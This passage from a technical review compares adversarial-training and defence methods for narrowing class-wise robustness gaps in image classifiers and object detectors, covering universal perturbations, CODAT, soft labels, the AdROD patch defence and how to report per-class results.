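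Both kinds of training widened the gap between classes under the class-wise attack. The standard detector's AP was below 0.1 in every class, with a standard deviation across classes of only 0.020. Both methods improved every class, but AP rose by more than 0.3 for cars and by less than 0.06 for cows. The table doesn't include clean AP by class, so it is unclear how much of this difference also exists without an attack.

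Chen and colleagues say class-wise training is less effective on VOC because its images contain few classes. This makes sense because if an image contains only people, averaging within the class just divides their total loss by a constant, which doesn't change the sign of each gradient, and the attack uses only the sign. But the explanation may be incomplete, because the two attacks do differ on VOC. The object-wise detector had an mAP of 0.229 under the object-wise attack and 0.203 under the class-wise one. COCO would be a better test because its images contain more classes, and results for each class could show whether the higher mAP came from the weak classes.

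### Training against universal perturbations

Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations made for each image, should also help against universal perturbations, because the search on a single image could have found any universal perturbation within the same size limit. In classifier experiments by Benz and colleagues, this training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a universal perturbation from 20.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 83.8%.

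Universal adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less. It keeps one perturbation throughout training and updates it alongside the network. For each batch of images, it computes the gradients once and uses them to adjust the network to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. This takes hardly more time than normal training.

Benz and colleagues replaced the single perturbation with one for each class. They reasoned that a single perturbation attacks some classes much more than others, so the network gets little training against attacks on the rest. Their algorithm adds the "cat" perturbation to every cat in the batch, the "ship" perturbation to every ship, and so on. It then updates the network and all the perturbations together, and trims each perturbation to the budget of 8.

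| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a universal perturbation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 94.9 | 20.9 |
| Image-specific | 83.8 | 82.6 |
| Universal, one perturbation | 93.7 | 88.5 |
| Universal, one per class | 93.6 | 93.0 |

The network trained with one perturbation was weakest on birds, cats, deer and dogs. Benz and colleagues write that class-specific perturbations made these classes much more robust, but they show the accuracies only in a graph. The average loss still limits how much any one class can have lost. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so the average loss of 0.6 points with class-specific perturbations adds up to six points over the ten classes. If no class gained accuracy under attack, none can have lost more than about six points. With a single training perturbation, the total loss was 52 points, so one class could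 have lost much more.

The method also improved average robustness on other datasets, though by less on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under attack rose from 66.8% to 68.2%. These tests used one perturbation shared by all classes. Benz and colleagues also computed new class-specific perturbations for the trained network and published pictures of them, but did not report how accurate the network was under them. Class-specific perturbations would have been the harder test, since they had done more damage to the standard network.

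### Raising the worst class

Newer methods for classifiers try to directly improve performance on the weakest classes. They use image-specific perturbations, so they show how training can narrow a class gap in general, but not whether it can narrow the gap that universal perturbations cause.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, present CODAT, which gives more weight to classes with a high loss. It minimises

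average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

where η controls how far the weights may move away from equal. Suppose three classes have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and η is 0.5. The objective is 2 + √(0.5 × 0.667) = 2.58, which is the same as giving the classes weights of 0.04, 0.33 and 0.62. Training therefore concentrates on the third class and nearly ignores the first. With an η of 0.9, the first class would get a negative weight, and training would try to *increase* its loss. A method that narrows the gap can in principle do so by damaging the best class.

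Zhi and colleagues compared CODAT with six other methods on CIFAR-10, four of which appear below. They attacked each network with a 100-step version of PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger standard test. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Clean average | AutoAttack average | Worst class, PGD | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic adversarial training | 83.8 | 47.0 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
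| TRADES | 82.4 | 49.5 | 28.5 | 24.5 |
| CFOL | 81.4 | 43.0 | 32.3 | 22.1 |
| WAT | 80.1 | 46.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| CODAT | 80.6 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 32.3 |

Compared with basic adversarial training, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 13.5 points and lowered average robustness by less than half a point. It beat WAT by 1.4 points, or 14 of the 1,000 test images in a class, which could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, since each class has 100 test images.

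Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the training labels instead of the weights, using soft labels that spread some of the probability over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, with a smoothing value of 0.2, the correct class gets 0.8 and the other nine classes share the rest. Using 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones gives the network a stronger signal on the hard ones. In a ResNet-18, this raised robust accuracy on the two hardest classes from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%. Their full method adjusts the labels automatically during training.

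The results on unbalanced training data may be the most relevant to detectors, since COCO has far more images of people than of stop signs. The 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues (a different team) corrects for class frequency, gives more weight to classes that do badly under attack, and penalises the network for confusing rare classes with particular common ones. On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet's robust accuracy from 26.3% to 35.3% overall and from 13.2% to 27.9% on the eight rarest classes. These figures imply that robust accuracy on the two most common classes fell from about 79% to 65%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 65 points to 37, partly because the common classes got worse.

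Higher average robustness doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) added labels that tell an ImageNet classifier during training whether an image was perturbed. The average error under attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation across classes only fell from 15.8 to 15.3 points. They don't report results for the worst class. The error under attack is only six points above the clean error, a small difference for a perturbation budget of almost 8, but they tested only one kind of attack, and a stronger one might widen that difference.

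### What has to change for detectors

Each of a classifier's training images belongs to one class, so a method can give "cat" more weight by weighting cat pictures more heavily. For a detector, the method has to weight individual objects, because a street photograph may contain 12 people and a stop sign, and weighting the whole image more heavily would mostly add weight to people. The class-specific perturbations of Benz and colleagues cause a similar problem, because the trainer can't add the "person" and "stop sign" perturbations to the same pixels without exceeding the limit on perturbation size or weakening both. One option is to choose one of the image's classes at random each time and add only its perturbation.

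Rare classes also make the loss for each class hard to estimate, because CODAT calculates it separately for every batch. Chen and colleagues used batches of 56 images in their speed test. About 1.5% of COCO's training images contain a stop sign, so around 44% of random batches of that size would contain none. A version of CODAT for detectors would need to store each class's loss from earlier batches or choose images so that every class appears in each batch.

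Most of a detector's candidate boxes cover background, which has no equivalent in these classifier methods. If training gives more weight to missed stop signs but not to false ones, the detector may learn to report stop signs too often. Chen and colleagues train on all the boxes whose IoU with a true object is above 0.5, and on a share of the background boxes. Anyone designing a worst-class method would have to decide how much weight to give the background boxes, and whether a false stop sign adds to the loss for stop signs or for background.

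Box errors need separate treatment too. A class can score badly because the detector misclassifies its objects or because it misplaces their boxes, and sharper labels could help only with misclassification. Box loss and label loss are also on different scales, so a class may look like the worst only because its objects are hard to box accurately.

### Protection for one class may not extend to others

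Training against attacks on one class could protect the others as well if the detector learned to ignore adversarial patterns in general. The closest evidence comes from patches. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a small YOLO detector against patches on stop signs and tested it on four kinds of object. The table shows how often an attack made the detector miss the object, mislabel it or misplace its box:

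| Object and patch | Standard detector (%) | Trained on stop-sign patches (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop sign, four designs | 38–85 | 9–19 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3 | 23.4 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 61.4 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 50.4 |

The training prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks on stop signs, between a third and a half on cars and traffic lights, and almost none on people. However, the patches on the other objects also differed from those on stop signs in shape, size and position, so the results don't show that the change of class weakened the protection.

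Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns and tested two detectors, one trained on patches on stop signs and the other on patches on people. Both had trained on solid patches, so the semi-transparent patterns were new to both, but the detector trained on patches on people did noticeably worse. This suggests that the object class used in training matters, although the two sets of training patches may have differed in other ways.

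This study uses adversarial training only as a comparison method. AdROD generates a new set of slightly different detectors for each frame, so that a patch is unlikely to fool all of them. It trains only on clean images. Attack success rates against AdROD ranged from 9% to 29% over the ten patch tests, and were more even than those against the detector trained on stop signs. But Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change every pixel of the camera image, which rules out the full-image universal perturbations that Teli and Oh used.

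### How to judge a defence

Anyone who claims that a defence narrows the class gap should report clean and attacked scores for every class, before and after the defence. Retention alone can be misleading, because adversarial training often reduces the number of objects that the detector finds in clean images. Suppose a test contains 100 stop signs:

| | Found in clean images | Still found under attack | Retention |
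|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the defence | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| After the defence | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Retention more than doubles, but the detector finds only four more signs under attack and misses 40 more without an attack. The signs it no longer finds without an attack were probably the hardest to detect, so retention would have risen even if the defence had done nothing for the rest. Reporting detections with and without the attack as shares of all labelled stop signs avoids this problem.

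The evaluator also has to compute new perturbations against the defended detector. The AdROD tests on different objects used patches computed on the undefended detector, so the low success rates on stop signs after adversarial training may be partly due to poor transfer. Wu and colleagues recomputed a stop-sign patch against AdROD, assuming an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers used at run time. The success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%.

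The evaluator should recompute both the shared and the class-specific universal perturbations. The attack also has to be strong, because a weak one can produce the wrong ranking of defences. In the CODAT comparison, CFOL's worst class scored almost four points higher than TRADES's under PGD but more than two points lower under AutoAttack.

Finally, the evaluator should check that no class got worse, either on clean images or under attack. The gap can shrink because the strongest class lost accuracy, as seems to have happened with the common classes in the unbalanced CIFAR-10 experiment. Small losses may be due to chance, so the developer should train each version several times and decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. The limit should probably be stricter for clean images, because a car has to detect people on every journey but may never be attacked.
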